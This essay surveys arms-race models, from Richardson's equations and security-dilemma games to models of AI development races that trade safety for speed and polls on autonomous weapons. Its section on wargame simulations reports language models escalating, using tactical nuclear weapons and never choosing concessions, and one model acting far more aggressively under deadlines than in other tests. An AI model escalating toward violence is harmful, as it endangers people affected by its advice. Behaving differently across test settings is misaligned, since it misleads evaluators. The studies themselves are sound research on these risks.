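| 20 per cent | 9.1 | 31.6 | 50 |
| 30 per cent | 11.1 | 85.9 | never settles |

An overestimate of 20 per cent thus multiplies the final level by five. Both countries settle at 50, but each sees the other at 60 and believes it is behind. The tipping point is an overestimate of 25 per cent, where the inflated reaction exactly cancels the restraint.

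During the first decade, an official watching the build-up would find it hard to tell whether it would level off. After ten years, the race that levels off and the one that never does differ by only two units.

The outcome also depends on whether one country or both misjudge the other. If only the first country overestimates by 30 per cent, the race does settle, with about 24 units for that country and 21 for its rival. The accurate country has more than doubled its arms because its rival misjudged it. If both underestimate by 20 per cent, they settle at about 5.6 units each. The model can't show whether a low estimate is safe, because its equations contain no penalty for being too weak when a war comes.

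Governments also react late, since they need time to gather intelligence, debate budgets and build factories. Faria and Martynyuk studied a version in which every reaction comes after a delay. They proved that this version is stable only if ab > kl and the delay is shorter than a certain threshold. In the example with accurate estimates, the threshold is about 1.7 years by their formula. With a longer delay, any small lead swings back and forth between the countries and gets larger each time, because each is still reacting to a lead that the other has already lost. They also found that an earlier analysis had put the threshold three times too high.

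Faria and Martynyuk's conclusion that peace is impossible beyond some reaction time, even if both sides want it, is too strong. Their model assumes that each country reacts to its own costs just as late as it reacts to its rival's weapons. If each country reacted to its own costs immediately and only its reaction to the rival were delayed, ab > kl would guarantee stability however long the delay. A finance ministry usually knows what its own country spends well before an intelligence agency knows what a rival has built, so the second version seems closer to the truth.

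### How well the equations fit real spending

Richardson tested his equations against the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary from 1909 to 1913. The yearly increase in their combined spending rose almost linearly with the amount they were already spending, as the equations predict for two similar sides. But five years of budgets give only four yearly increases, and four points could fall near a line for many other reasons.

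Reaction models gave mixed results when fitted to American and Soviet military spending during the Cold War. The estimated effect of one country's spending on the other's was often weak or changed with the years chosen, and a country's previous budget tended to predict its next one better than its rival's budget did. Some studies have found a clearer reaction between India and Pakistan. Reaction models therefore fit some rivalries in some periods, but they are not a general law.

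A model in which states react to each other's arms can fit spending data well even when no reaction exists. If two countries each raise military spending by 3 per cent a year because their economies grow at that rate, their budgets will rise together almost perfectly, though neither government has considered the other's. Such a model can also miss a real reaction, because a country may respond to a rival's bombers by buying air defences and cancelling tanks, leaving its total spending unchanged.

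In the equations, the reaction k and the overestimate m appear only as the product k(1 + m), so spending figures can't distinguish a government that reacts mildly to an inflated estimate from one that reacts strongly to an accurate estimate. To tell them apart, a researcher needs to know what the government believed at the time. Records of those beliefs exist for the missile gap, but they don't fit the equations very well, since the United States kept ordering missiles after sharply lowering its estimate of the Soviet force.

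### Why states that want peace may still arm

Richardson's equations don't explain why a government reacts to another's arms, and later writers used game theory to explain it. Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, set out the security dilemma in detail in the 1970s. In his version, two states would both most prefer that neither armed, but each would rather arm than be caught unarmed. Each therefore does what it expects the other to do, and if both arm, both are worse off than if neither had. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone.

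Jervis thought the danger depended on whether attack was easier than defence, and on whether states could tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. According to *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004), he also argued that spirals happen partly because leaders do not understand them. If misunderstanding were the only cause, better-informed leaders could avoid most arms races.

*Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (Kydd, 1997) showed that suspicion can grow even when every state reasons correctly. In the model, some states are greedy and others only want security. A state does not know which kind it faces, or how much the other state fears it. Greedy states have more reason to build weapons, so a state that sees a build-up should think it more likely that the builder is greedy, even though the builder may only want security.

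A state that only wants security can try to prove it by limiting its arms, and Kydd found that weak states and states that stand to lose a lot from arms racing and war are especially likely to do so. To be convincing, the restraint has to carry some risk, because a greedy state would also make a concession that had no military value. But a very large concession could leave the state open to attack.

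Kydd later argued that "tragic" spirals, in which all the states want only security, are probably a small share of conflicts, particularly as information improves. In *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023) dispute this for rivals who meet repeatedly. They distinguish mistrust (doubt about a rival's aims or capabilities), misperception (a faulty view of what the rival did), and misunderstanding (doubt about what the rival saw or how far it trusts you).

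Suppose state A cancels a weapons test, but state B's sensors falsely report that the test went ahead, so B puts its forces on alert. A does not know about the false report, so the alert looks unprovoked and A responds in kind. Each now has real evidence of the other's hostility. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that one such error can start a long period of conflict, and that tragic conflict can stay fairly likely even as errors become extremely rare. They cite Nancy Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan as a real case of two sides understanding one event differently. Most Americans thought the visit was consistent with existing policy, while China saw it as a significant escalation.

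### How a few hostile governments can lead everyone to arm

Baliga and Sjöström modelled a situation in which nearly all governments would rather not arm but a few would arm whatever the rival did. Each government decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to build a new weapon. Each has its own cost of building, c, which the other doesn't know. If a government stays unarmed and the rival builds, it loses d. If it builds alone, it gains µ minus c. If neither builds, both get zero. The cost need not be money, and could include a leader's reluctance or the social programmes the money would have paid for.

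A hypothetical example shows how arming spreads. Suppose a government loses d = 100 if it stays unarmed while its rival builds, and gains µ = 4 if it builds while its rival stays unarmed. The cost of building, c, is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 80. The 5 per cent of governments with a cost below 4 build no matter what. A government with a cost of 8 would stay unarmed if it were sure its rival would too. But staying unarmed carries a 5 per cent chance of losing 100, an expected loss of 5. Building costs 8 and brings a 95 per cent chance of gaining 4, so the expected loss is only 4.2 and the government builds.

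The rival can make the same calculation. It now expects every government with a cost up to 8.8, or 11 per cent of them, to build, so slightly more reluctant governments decide to build as well. The share rises to 18 per cent, then 27, then 37, and by the eighth step it includes every government. Because these are steps in reasoning and take no time, two governments that both follow them to the end will arm immediately, before either has seen the other build anything.

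The result depends on the costs. If c could be anywhere up to 200, 2 per cent of governments would build no matter what, and the spread would stop at just under 4 per cent, because many governments would rather risk losing 100 than pay so much. The spread can also stop if too few governments are almost as eager as the hostile ones. Baliga and Sjöström's general condition for everyone to arm is that, for every cost c, the share of governments with costs up to c, multiplied by d, is at least c. Kydd's model has only greedy states and states that want security, so if greedy states are rare enough, the others have no reason to arm.

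Military software may be closer to the first example than to the second. If a government thinks a program is cheap and that being without it could lose a war, it compares a small c with a very large d. Fear of accidents has the opposite effect because it raises c, and models in which states also choose how safe to be address that fear directly.

### When talk can stop the spread

Baliga and Sjöström found a way for messages between governments to carry information about arms, although such talk would seem useless. Without a court to enforce it, an arms control treaty is only talk, and every government has a reason to claim to be peaceful, because even one that plans to attack wants its rival to stay unarmed.

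Before choosing whether to arm, each government publicly says "Hawk" or "Dove". The most reluctant governments say Dove sincerely. The most aggressive also say Dove, because they hope to arm against a trusting rival. Governments in between say Hawk. They care most about matching the rival's choice, since they don't want to arm needlessly or be caught unarmed. If both say Hawk, neither arms, because each has learned that the other is tough but not set on arming. If one says Hawk and the other says Dove, both arm. If both say Dove, the reluctant governments stay unarmed and the aggressive ones arm.

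Two hawkish messages lead to peace because a government determined to arm would have said Dove. Saying Hawk would hurt such a government by putting trusting rivals on their guard.

With the invented numbers above, everyone arms if nobody talks. If governments do talk, Baliga and Sjöström's equations give a 44 per cent chance that neither side builds. That chance rises to about 73 per cent if the share of governments that would always build falls from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, and it approaches certainty only as such governments become extremely rare. In the 5 per cent case, about a quarter of encounters end with one side armed and the other deceived. Baliga and Sjöström compare this with the naval agreement of 1935. Hitler accepted a fleet 35 per cent the size of Britain's in that agreement, but later abandoned it. In the case of the 1963 test ban treaty, they think both sides may have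 sent sincere messages.

These historical cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because a reader who knows how the talks ended can sort the governments into types to match. Messages can also fail if each side ignores them, which is another stable outcome of the same game. Talking about intentions doesn't help if the problem is a warning system that raises false alarms, because each side then has to worry about an attack that nobody intended, however honest the other is. This limit matters more for nuclear warning than for buying drones.

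*The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström 2011) describes how an extremist can raise tension with a public statement even when everyone knows the extremist wants conflict. Both leaders would be better off ignoring the statement, but ignoring it is too risky for a leader who expects the other to react. By this logic, an alarming claim about a rival's weapons could speed up an arms race even if both governments knew that the speaker stood to gain from one.

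They also describe a case in which inspections make matters worse. A small country has a secret weapons programme, and its powerful neighbour may be either greedy or fearful. A greedy neighbour would attack if it knew the country was unarmed, and a fearful one would attack if it knew the country was armed. Either may hold back if it is unsure whether the country is armed. The example requires real uncertainty about the neighbour's motives. If the neighbour is known to be only fearful, an unarmed country should let the inspectors in.

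All these models start from mistrust, but many arms races may have another cause. Kydd's *Arms Races and Arms Control* models the view that races arise because two states want incompatible things and at least one may be unable to afford the race. A state then keeps spending partly to find out whether its rival will give up. More accurate estimates of weapons would not end such a race, since neither side misjudged the other's aims. Kydd's model also supports critics' complaint that arms control is hardest to achieve when states need it most.

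### Simulations in which language models play states

Researchers can use language models to run the same crisis repeatedly, which they can't do with real governments. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put eight fictional nations in each simulation, all run by copies of one model. They tested five models from 2023 or earlier, including GPT-4, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2. On each of 14 simulated days, every nation could choose among 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. Another model then described the consequences. The researchers ran ten simulations for each model in each of three scenarios, which began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident.

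Average military capacity rose for every model in every scenario, even though the models could have disarmed and gained political stability and international influence by doing so. Rivera and colleagues speculated that the models equated military spending with security. Most models rarely launched nuclear strikes. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched none, while a version of GPT-4 without safety training used nuclear weapons in about 7 per cent of its actions.

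Rivera and colleagues called the rise a sign of arms-race dynamics, but it doesn't prove that the nations were reacting to each other. In Richardson's terms, it could come from g and h instead of k and l. The researchers gave some nations the goal of changing the world order and acknowledged that they had not sufficiently studied the models without conflicting goals. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change one nation's arms and see whether the others responded. The models they tested are also long out of date, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

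Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, simulated 21 nuclear crises with newer language models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played the leader of one of two nuclear-armed rivals. On every turn it assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

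In 95 per cent of the games, both sides made nuclear threats or similar signals. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning strikes below the level of all-out war, in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because Payne had included random accidents that made a chosen action more severe. No model ever picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, and the mildest choice any model made was to return to the starting position.

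GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Facing a deadline resembles believing that a rival's lead will become permanent, because a loss at the deadline was final. However, Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios and did not run the same scenario with and without one, so he could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the rest of the scenario. The effect was also not common to all models, since Claude's typical peak of escalation was about the same with or without a deadline.

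The simulations are good evidence that these language models, given these instructions, often escalate and seldom concede. They also show that a model can look restrained in one setting and behave very differently in another. For example, a military that tested GPT-5.2 only in games without deadlines would have badly misjudged how it behaves with them.

Simulations in which language models play national leaders are much weaker evidence about governments than about the models. A simulated leader has no factories to build, no voters or generals who might object, and no risk of dying in a war. In the 2024 study, actions also took effect immediately, whereas real procurement takes years. Human players in comparable wargames tend to be more cautious, according to Rivera and colleagues, and Payne cites another study in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts.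 The models were also probably trained on a great deal of writing about deterrence and escalation, so if they act out a security dilemma, they may be reproducing Jervis's theory rather than providing independent evidence for it.

The results would matter more directly if governments used such models as advisers. Software that consistently favoured arming would strengthen a government's reaction to its rival, and if both rivals had such software, the effects would multiply, as in Richardson's condition. This depends on how far officials follow the advice, which a simulation without officials can't measure. An experiment could measure it by comparing the choices of officers who receive a model's advice with those of officers who don't.

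## Models of races in which safety is traded for speed

A new weapon can endanger the state that builds it, or both that state and its rival, especially if its builders skip tests to finish sooner. Richardson's equations and the security dilemma games treat the weapon as a threat only to the rival. In several other models, each competitor in a race decides how much safety to give up to finish first. Their results differ on whether a race is safer when the competitors know how close they are.

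### The precipice model

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to µ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

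A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Teams' capabilities range from 0 to µ, so µ measures how much skill matters compared with haste. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score, which rarely changes the winner when µ is 10 but nearly always could when µ is 0.1. The risk of disaster falls as µ rises, and it increases with enmity between teams. Extra teams usually add to the risk too, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams cut corners then, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

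### Two teams and what they know

For two teams, the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived give these chances of disaster:

| µ | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the first row, a team that knows nothing has an even chance of winning. If it cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by half a point. But the cut also adds one point to the chance of disaster if the team wins, which it would do half the time anyway. At total safety these effects balance, so neither team cuts anything.

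A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses a safety level of x/2. A weak team takes more risk because it has little chance of winning otherwise, while a strong one can be careful and still have a good chance. The stronger team still always wins, so the danger comes from races in which both teams are weak.

When both teams' capabilities are public, the gap between them determines the risk. With enmity at 1, the second team gains nothing from losing safely and would give up all precautions to win. The leader therefore has to lower its safety level to the size of the gap. Suppose the capabilities are 1.9 and 1.8. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90 per cent. If it had known only its own capability, it would have chosen 0.95, and the chance would have been 5 per cent.

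Disclosure lowers the risk if the teams are far apart in capability. With capabilities of 1.0 and 0.2, it cuts the chance of disaster from 50 per cent to 20 per cent. For the first row's race, the formulas imply that disclosure lowers the risk whenever the weaker team has less than half the stronger one's capability, which is true of half of all pairings. The average risk still rises because disclosure adds more risk in close races than it removes in the others.

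Armstrong and colleagues' conclusion that information increases the danger is too general even for their own model. As the third row shows, a race with public capabilities can be safer than one in which each team knows only its own, if enmity is low and skill matters little. The average is also a poor guide for a government that already has a rough idea of the gap. No government can choose the safest case, in which teams don't know even their own capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues thought the AI research of the time came close to this case, since teams knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

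### When luck affects who wins

In the precipice model, the highest score always wins, however small the lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the model but gave luck a part in the result. If k₁ and k₂ are the two states' scores, the first state wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. They call m the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning if m is 1, 65 per cent if m is 6, and 99 per cent if m is 50. The precipice model is the limiting case in which m is infinite.

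More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to change the winner. Decisiveness also determines whether disclosure helps. In the simulation, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, making capabilities public rather than private increased the risk when decisiveness (m) was above 6 and reduced it when m was below 6. In a highly decisive race, two close rivals that know each other's capabilities cut corners because a tiny lead would decide the outcome. Once luck matters more, they have little reason to do so, and they restore their precautions faster than states that know only their own capability.

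The threshold of 6 applies only to those settings. When luck plays no part, the precipice formulas give a risk of about 49 per cent in both cases, so the advantage of secrecy disappears again at very high decisiveness.

The dispute over information is therefore mostly about how much luck affects research, how hostile the states are and how far apart they are. Disclosure is most likely to help if research is unpredictable or the weaker side is far behind. It is most likely to do harm when two hostile states are nearly level and both think a small lead will be enough. Both papers agree that the race is safest if states don't know even their own capabilities.

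A government can't look up m, and m can change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing key results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb would work and had a better idea of when. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a rise in decisiveness, and they warn that hype about rapid, certain progress can lead states to take needless risks.

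In a model where the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, each state invests less in safety because its precautions only partly protect it. A leader that tests everything carefully may still suffer from its rival's accident.

Their historical cases are less convincing than their mathematics. They treat the missile race of the 1950s as a case where the gap in capability was large and secrecy made the race dangerous, and the space race as one where the gap was small and publicity made it dangerous. But the two races began within months of each other between the same two states, and the size of the gap depends heavily on what counts as capability. The evidence for the missile race is also mostly about how many missiles the United States built, rather than how many precautions it skipped, which is what the model is about.

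### Leaders, laggards and safer technology

States in these models choose once, but in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), they can wait and learn. Each of two states has one of three levels of knowledge about a technology and, in each period, some chance of reaching the next level. A state at the top level can deploy the technology safely and is certain to succeed. A state at a lower level can wait or deploy the most powerful version it can build. At the second level, it can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster reduces both states' payoffs by 1, and losing reduces a state's payoff by e, which measures its enmity towards the winner.

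If two tied states both wait for the top level, each has an even chance of winning and so expects to lose e/2, where e is the level of enmity. Suppose enmity is 0.6, and deploying the weaker version has a 50 per cent chance of ending the race, in either victory or disaster. Under the model's condition, deploying early is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is below 15 per cent. At higher enmity, a state would accept a bigger risk.

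A state that is behind has more reason to gamble on a crude version, because it expects to lose if it waits. It will gamble if enmity is high and the crude version has a decent chance of working. Catching up then makes the race safer, because the state can get the same performance from a version it understands better. If enmity is moderate or the crude version is nearly useless, the state waits while it is behind, and the race becomes more dangerous once it catches up. In the precipice model with public capabilities, by contrast, a close race is always the most dangerous kind, because nobody can win more safely by learning first.

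Making a technology safer can also increase the total risk. In one modelled example, with enmity at 0.3, neither state uses the most powerful version of its technology if each use carries more than about a 20 per cent chance of disaster. If engineers reduce that chance to 16 per cent, both states use it whether they are ahead, behind or tied, and a disaster becomes more likely overall. Further improvements lower the total risk, because both states are already using it in all three positions. A safety advance may therefore speed up deployment and, if it is large enough, may also make deployment safe.

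Stafford and colleagues apply this to automated nuclear command and to autonomous weapons, which governments might judge safe enough while serious risks remain. They accept that safety research can still be useful, because hostile states may deploy a dangerous system anyway, and then any improvement helps. But the usual defence of such research assumes that it doesn't affect when anyone deploys, which may be false.

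Reducing enmity never makes matters worse in their model. *The IAEA Solution* examines a bargain in which the leader shares other discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. If the rewards for being first are high, the bargain works only for some sizes of the gap between them.

### When penalties for haste help

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, asked when a regulator should interfere in such a race. In their model, players copy others who have done well instead of calculating the best strategy, so successful strategies spread. Each player can develop safely, at a speed of 1 and some extra cost, or unsafely, at a higher speed s. A player using a third strategy starts safely and then copies the other player's previous move. A player that is always unsafe has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its gains.

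In a short race, the final prize matters far more than the earnings along the way. Suppose unsafe players move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones (s = 1.5), and two safe players facing each other get 1 unit each. Two unsafe players finish sooner, so each gets 1.5 units if it avoids a setback, or 1.5 × (1 − p) on average, where p is the chance of a setback. Both would therefore be better off safe if p is above 0.33. But an unsafe player facing a safe one takes the whole prize, worth 3 × (1 − p) on average, and leaves the safe player with nothing. Unsafe play therefore still spreads when p is anywhere below 0.78.

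This produces three zones:

- Above 0.78, players learn to be safe without a regulator.
- Between 0.33 and 0.78, they end up unsafe although all would be better off safe, so rules against haste reduce risk and increase everyone's payoff.
- Below 0.33, haste pays for everyone, and rules against it only slow useful work.

With more competitors the middle zone grows, since it takes only one unsafe player to win the race.

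The kind of penalty matters too. In the model, a regulator who catches a player being unsafe cancels that player's earnings for the round. In a short race, these earnings are tiny compared with the prize, so the thresholds don't depend on the chance of being caught. To deter unsafe play, the penalty would have to reduce the speed advantage or threaten the prize itself. In a long race, the earnings along the way matter more, so monitoring does deter unsafe play. But players may then stay safe even when a little more risk would benefit everyone.

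The zone in which haste is good for everyone probably doesn't apply to weapons. Han and colleagues measure welfare by the players' own payoffs, and two companies that finish sooner can both profit sooner. But if two rival armies both get a better targeting system a year early, their advantages may largely cancel out. Any extra risk of accidents would then be a loss to both, and the range in which rules against haste help would start near zero instead of at 0.33. This reasoning doesn't apply to systems that are useful whatever the rival has, such as software that helps evacuate wounded soldiers.

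### Recent models and an experiment

Newer models let competitors adjust their speed throughout the race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe (2026)* models two firms that can each choose any speed from a pause to a full race. Safety knowledge improves over time, and the danger depends on how far the leading firm has moved beyond that knowledge. The firms race permanently if the danger is low and show restraint if it is high. At levels in between, either behaviour can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Faster safety progress favours restraint, but in one version of the model racing remains possible even when safety improves almost as fast as the technology can advance.

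*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI (2026)* describes a result by Fudenberg and Koh, who also studied two firms facing a common risk of disaster. They found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities. In a repeated race, a firm can hold back on condition that its rival does, but only if it can tell whether the rival is holding back. Disclosure therefore has a benefit that the one-shot models leave out. The paper also reports a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed. These are models of companies, and a state cannot merge with its rival to reduce the number of competitors.

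In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) matched participants in pairs for a race of at least five rounds. In each round, a safe choice moved a participant forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the chance of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

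The preregistered predictions failed. Participants chose no more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. In a further analysis of 338 participants, the strongest predictor of a participant's choice was the opponent's last move. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one.

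The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen safely, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. That result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and lost significance when the researchers excluded first-round choices. Among participants who had just chosen unsafely while their opponent chose safely, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. The researchers looked for this pattern only after their main predictions had failed, so it needs to be tested in a new experiment before anyone relies on it.

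### How well the models fit military AI

Militaries rarely deploy AI all at once. An army can give a program to one unit, fix what breaks and then expand its use, so it may learn from small accidents before a large one. The precipice model ends with the first deployment, so it leaves out this kind of learning. But gradual deployment does not remove the pressure to hurry. In the 2026 models, low danger sustains racing, and each small update can look too minor to justify a delay.

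Military races also rarely have a single winner. An air force that gets new software six months after its rival has usually lost some advantage but not a war. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly argue that losing a race for fighter jets or tanks does little harm, so even bitter rivals have little reason to skimp on safety. In the models, this corresponds to lower enmity. If neither team knows its own or its rival's capability and µ is 1, the precipice formula gives a safety level of 0.5 at full enmity and total safety at half that enmity. A belief that the first state to get advanced AI will dominate permanently would raise enmity back towards its maximum, whether or not the belief is true.

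An unreliable weapon can also harm its owner, for instance by shooting down the owner's aircraft. This gives a military its own reason to test, but it may not be enough. In Han and colleagues' short race, unsafe play spread even though only the unsafe player suffered the setback. Stafford and colleagues found that their main results held when a disaster harmed only the state that caused it. They cite the Second World War, when more than 15,000 people died in aviation accidents on American soil as the US military rushed to modernise its aircraft. But both models assume a prize for arriving first, so they show less about routine purchases in peacetime.

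These models only partly fit nuclear command. An accidental nuclear war would be a disaster for both sides, as in the precipice model, but a state wins no obvious prize by being the first to automate its launch decisions. A state that automates because it fears losing its forces is trying to protect its ability to retaliate, a motive that none of these models describes.

None of the four main models has been fitted to data on military programmes. Their values for enmity, decisiveness and the chance of disaster are illustrative. The direction of an effect is therefore more informative than its size, and even the direction sometimes depends on these values.

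### A side that wrongly believes it is behind

In the four main models, competitors are right about whatever they know, so using the models to predict the effects of false beliefs requires a further assumption that a mistaken state acts as it would if its belief were true.

In the precipice model with public capabilities, if enmity is 0.5 and state A has a capability of 1.5 to state B's 0.9, A is far enough ahead to choose total safety. But if A wrongly believes that B's capability is 1.7, it chooses a safety level of only 0.2, according to the formula that Emery-Xu and colleagues give for the weaker side. A still wins, because B would lose even with no precautions, but A now has an 80 per cent chance of causing a disaster that it had no reason to risk. If A believed it was 0.5 or more behind, it would choose a safety level of 0.5, so the most dangerous mistake is to believe that one is only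 slightly behind.

If each state knows only its own capability, it cannot act on a false belief about a particular rival, but it can still misjudge where it stands among its rivals in general. A state that underestimates its position takes fewer precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain the American response to Soviet missile claims this way. In their version of the model, the mistake matters less when luck plays a large part, because cutting corners then gains little. They argue that the Soviet Union might have prevented the race by credibly revealing how few missiles it had. This is plausible, though Khrushchev would have had to give up his bluff.

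In the model of leaders and laggards, a state that wrongly believes it is behind would deploy its system early if the state were hostile enough and the crude version worked well enough. Otherwise, the same mistaken belief could make it wait. A claim that the rival is ahead might therefore slow a programme down if officials concluded they could not compete.

The players in Han and colleagues' model react to what others do and have no beliefs about who is ahead, so the comparable mistake is to think a rival has cut corners when it hasn't. If two players each copy the other's last move, one such mistake makes them take turns being unsafe, much as one false report can start a long conflict in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model.

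In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, the positions in the race were real, so it shows at most how people respond to falling behind, not how they respond to a false claim that they have. The researchers could test the effect of a false claim fairly easily by telling some participants that their opponent was further ahead than it was.

The models predict that a state would slow down once it learned the truth about its rival, since each choice depends on current beliefs. This fits Albert Einstein's later statement that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. But the Manhattan Project itself is a counterexample. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge, citing Daniel Ellsberg, that it kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

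## How publics and legislators react when a rival automates

Elected governments need voters and legislators to tolerate their military plans, but the race models leave out both groups. Pollsters and political scientists have therefore asked people what their country should do if others build AI weapons, or if an enemy lets a computer decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Americans usually become more willing to build AI weapons when a question mentions a rival. In British experiments on nuclear automation, the clearest reactions were fear of a launch and some willingness to back down. Support for military spending did not clearly rise.

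### Polls that mention a rival

In August 2018, Brookings, a Washington think tank, asked 2,000 American internet users about developing AI for warfare. Thirty per cent were in favour, 39 per cent were against and the rest were unsure. Brookings then asked the same question on the assumption that adversaries were already developing the technology. Support rose to 45 per cent and opposition fell to 25 per cent.

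Gallup found a similar shift seven years later, in a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit. Gallup's report, *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* by Vigers and Lall, put support for American development of AI-enabled autonomous weapons at 39 per cent and opposition at 48 per cent. If other nations developed such weapons first, 53 per cent would support American development and 32 per cent would oppose it. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* gives the sample as 3,128 adults and reports that strong support rose by 13 points to 25 per cent. Firm support also accounted for most of the rise in the Brookings poll, where "definitely yes" went from 18 to 29 per cent.

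Someone who answers no and then yes isn't being inconsistent, and may simply have the same preferences as the states in Jervis's stag hunt.

Asking the same people two versions of a question in a row gives weaker evidence than randomly assigning each person one version. Respondents who have just said no can see which detail changed in the second question and may take it as a hint to change their answer. Others may stick to their first answer to avoid looking inconsistent, which would make the measured shift too small. The poll can't show which tendency is stronger. If a researcher instead gives each version to a randomly chosen half of the sample, nobody sees the contrast, and any difference too large to be chance must come from the wording. Gallup describes its result as a shift in the same public's views, so its poll probably has the same weakness as the Brookings poll.

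Many Americans may also have had China or Russia in mind when they answered the first question in each poll, which didn't describe a world without rivals. In Gallup's survey, 87 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within two decades. If so, the second question mostly reminded them of a rival they were already considering, and the shift in their answers understates how much rivals matter to them.

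### Experiments with random assignment

*AI on the Battlefield?* reports an experiment within a survey of 2,500 Americans. Telling respondents that rivals were already developing lethal autonomous weapons raised support for such weapons, so question order probably does not fully explain the shift in the polls. The same information did not change support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield, so people who wanted to match a rival were apparently still willing to negotiate with it.

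The paper concludes that concern for security can override moral objections. But information that allies were developing the weapons also raised support, which security concerns explain less well, since a British autonomous drone does not threaten the United States. Some respondents may find a weapon more acceptable if friendly countries are building it.

In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, had earlier tested other reasons for thinking autonomous weapons necessary. He compared people who saw a plain question with people who read that the weapons would, for example, protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. He used a convenience sample (people who were easy to recruit), though its answers to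 the plain question resembled those in an earlier survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter.

Horowitz had inferred from his survey that it was too early to say autonomous weapons violated the Martens Clause, a provision in the law of war that appeals to the "public conscience" where treaties are silent. Carpenter objected in Duck of Minerva's *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016). She argued that his questions made people think only about short-term military necessity and ignore civilian casualties, so the answers did not measure conscience. Her own 2013 survey had found that most Americans, including most military personnel, opposed the weapons, and campaigners cite such opposition as evidence of the public conscience. Horowitz said he had only tested whether context changes opinion.

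Carpenter's legal argument is stronger, but Horowitz's design is more useful for predicting what a government could persuade people to accept, because a defence minister asking for money will also stress necessity. However, the design leaves out what opponents would say in a real debate, since none of his versions described the weapons as worse than the alternatives. In a 2025 survey by the University of Maryland, 1,202 adults read the strongest arguments for and against a proposed treaty to ban the development of lethal autonomous weapons. Seventy-four per cent favoured working for the treaty, down from 81 per cent in 2024. This is compatible with Gallup's result, since a treaty would also bind rivals.

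Horowitz made the stronger claim, in The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, that moral qualms go away once adversaries are developing and deploying the technology. In Gallup's figures, almost a third of Americans still objected when other nations had gone first, which suggests that the qualms weaken but don't disappear.

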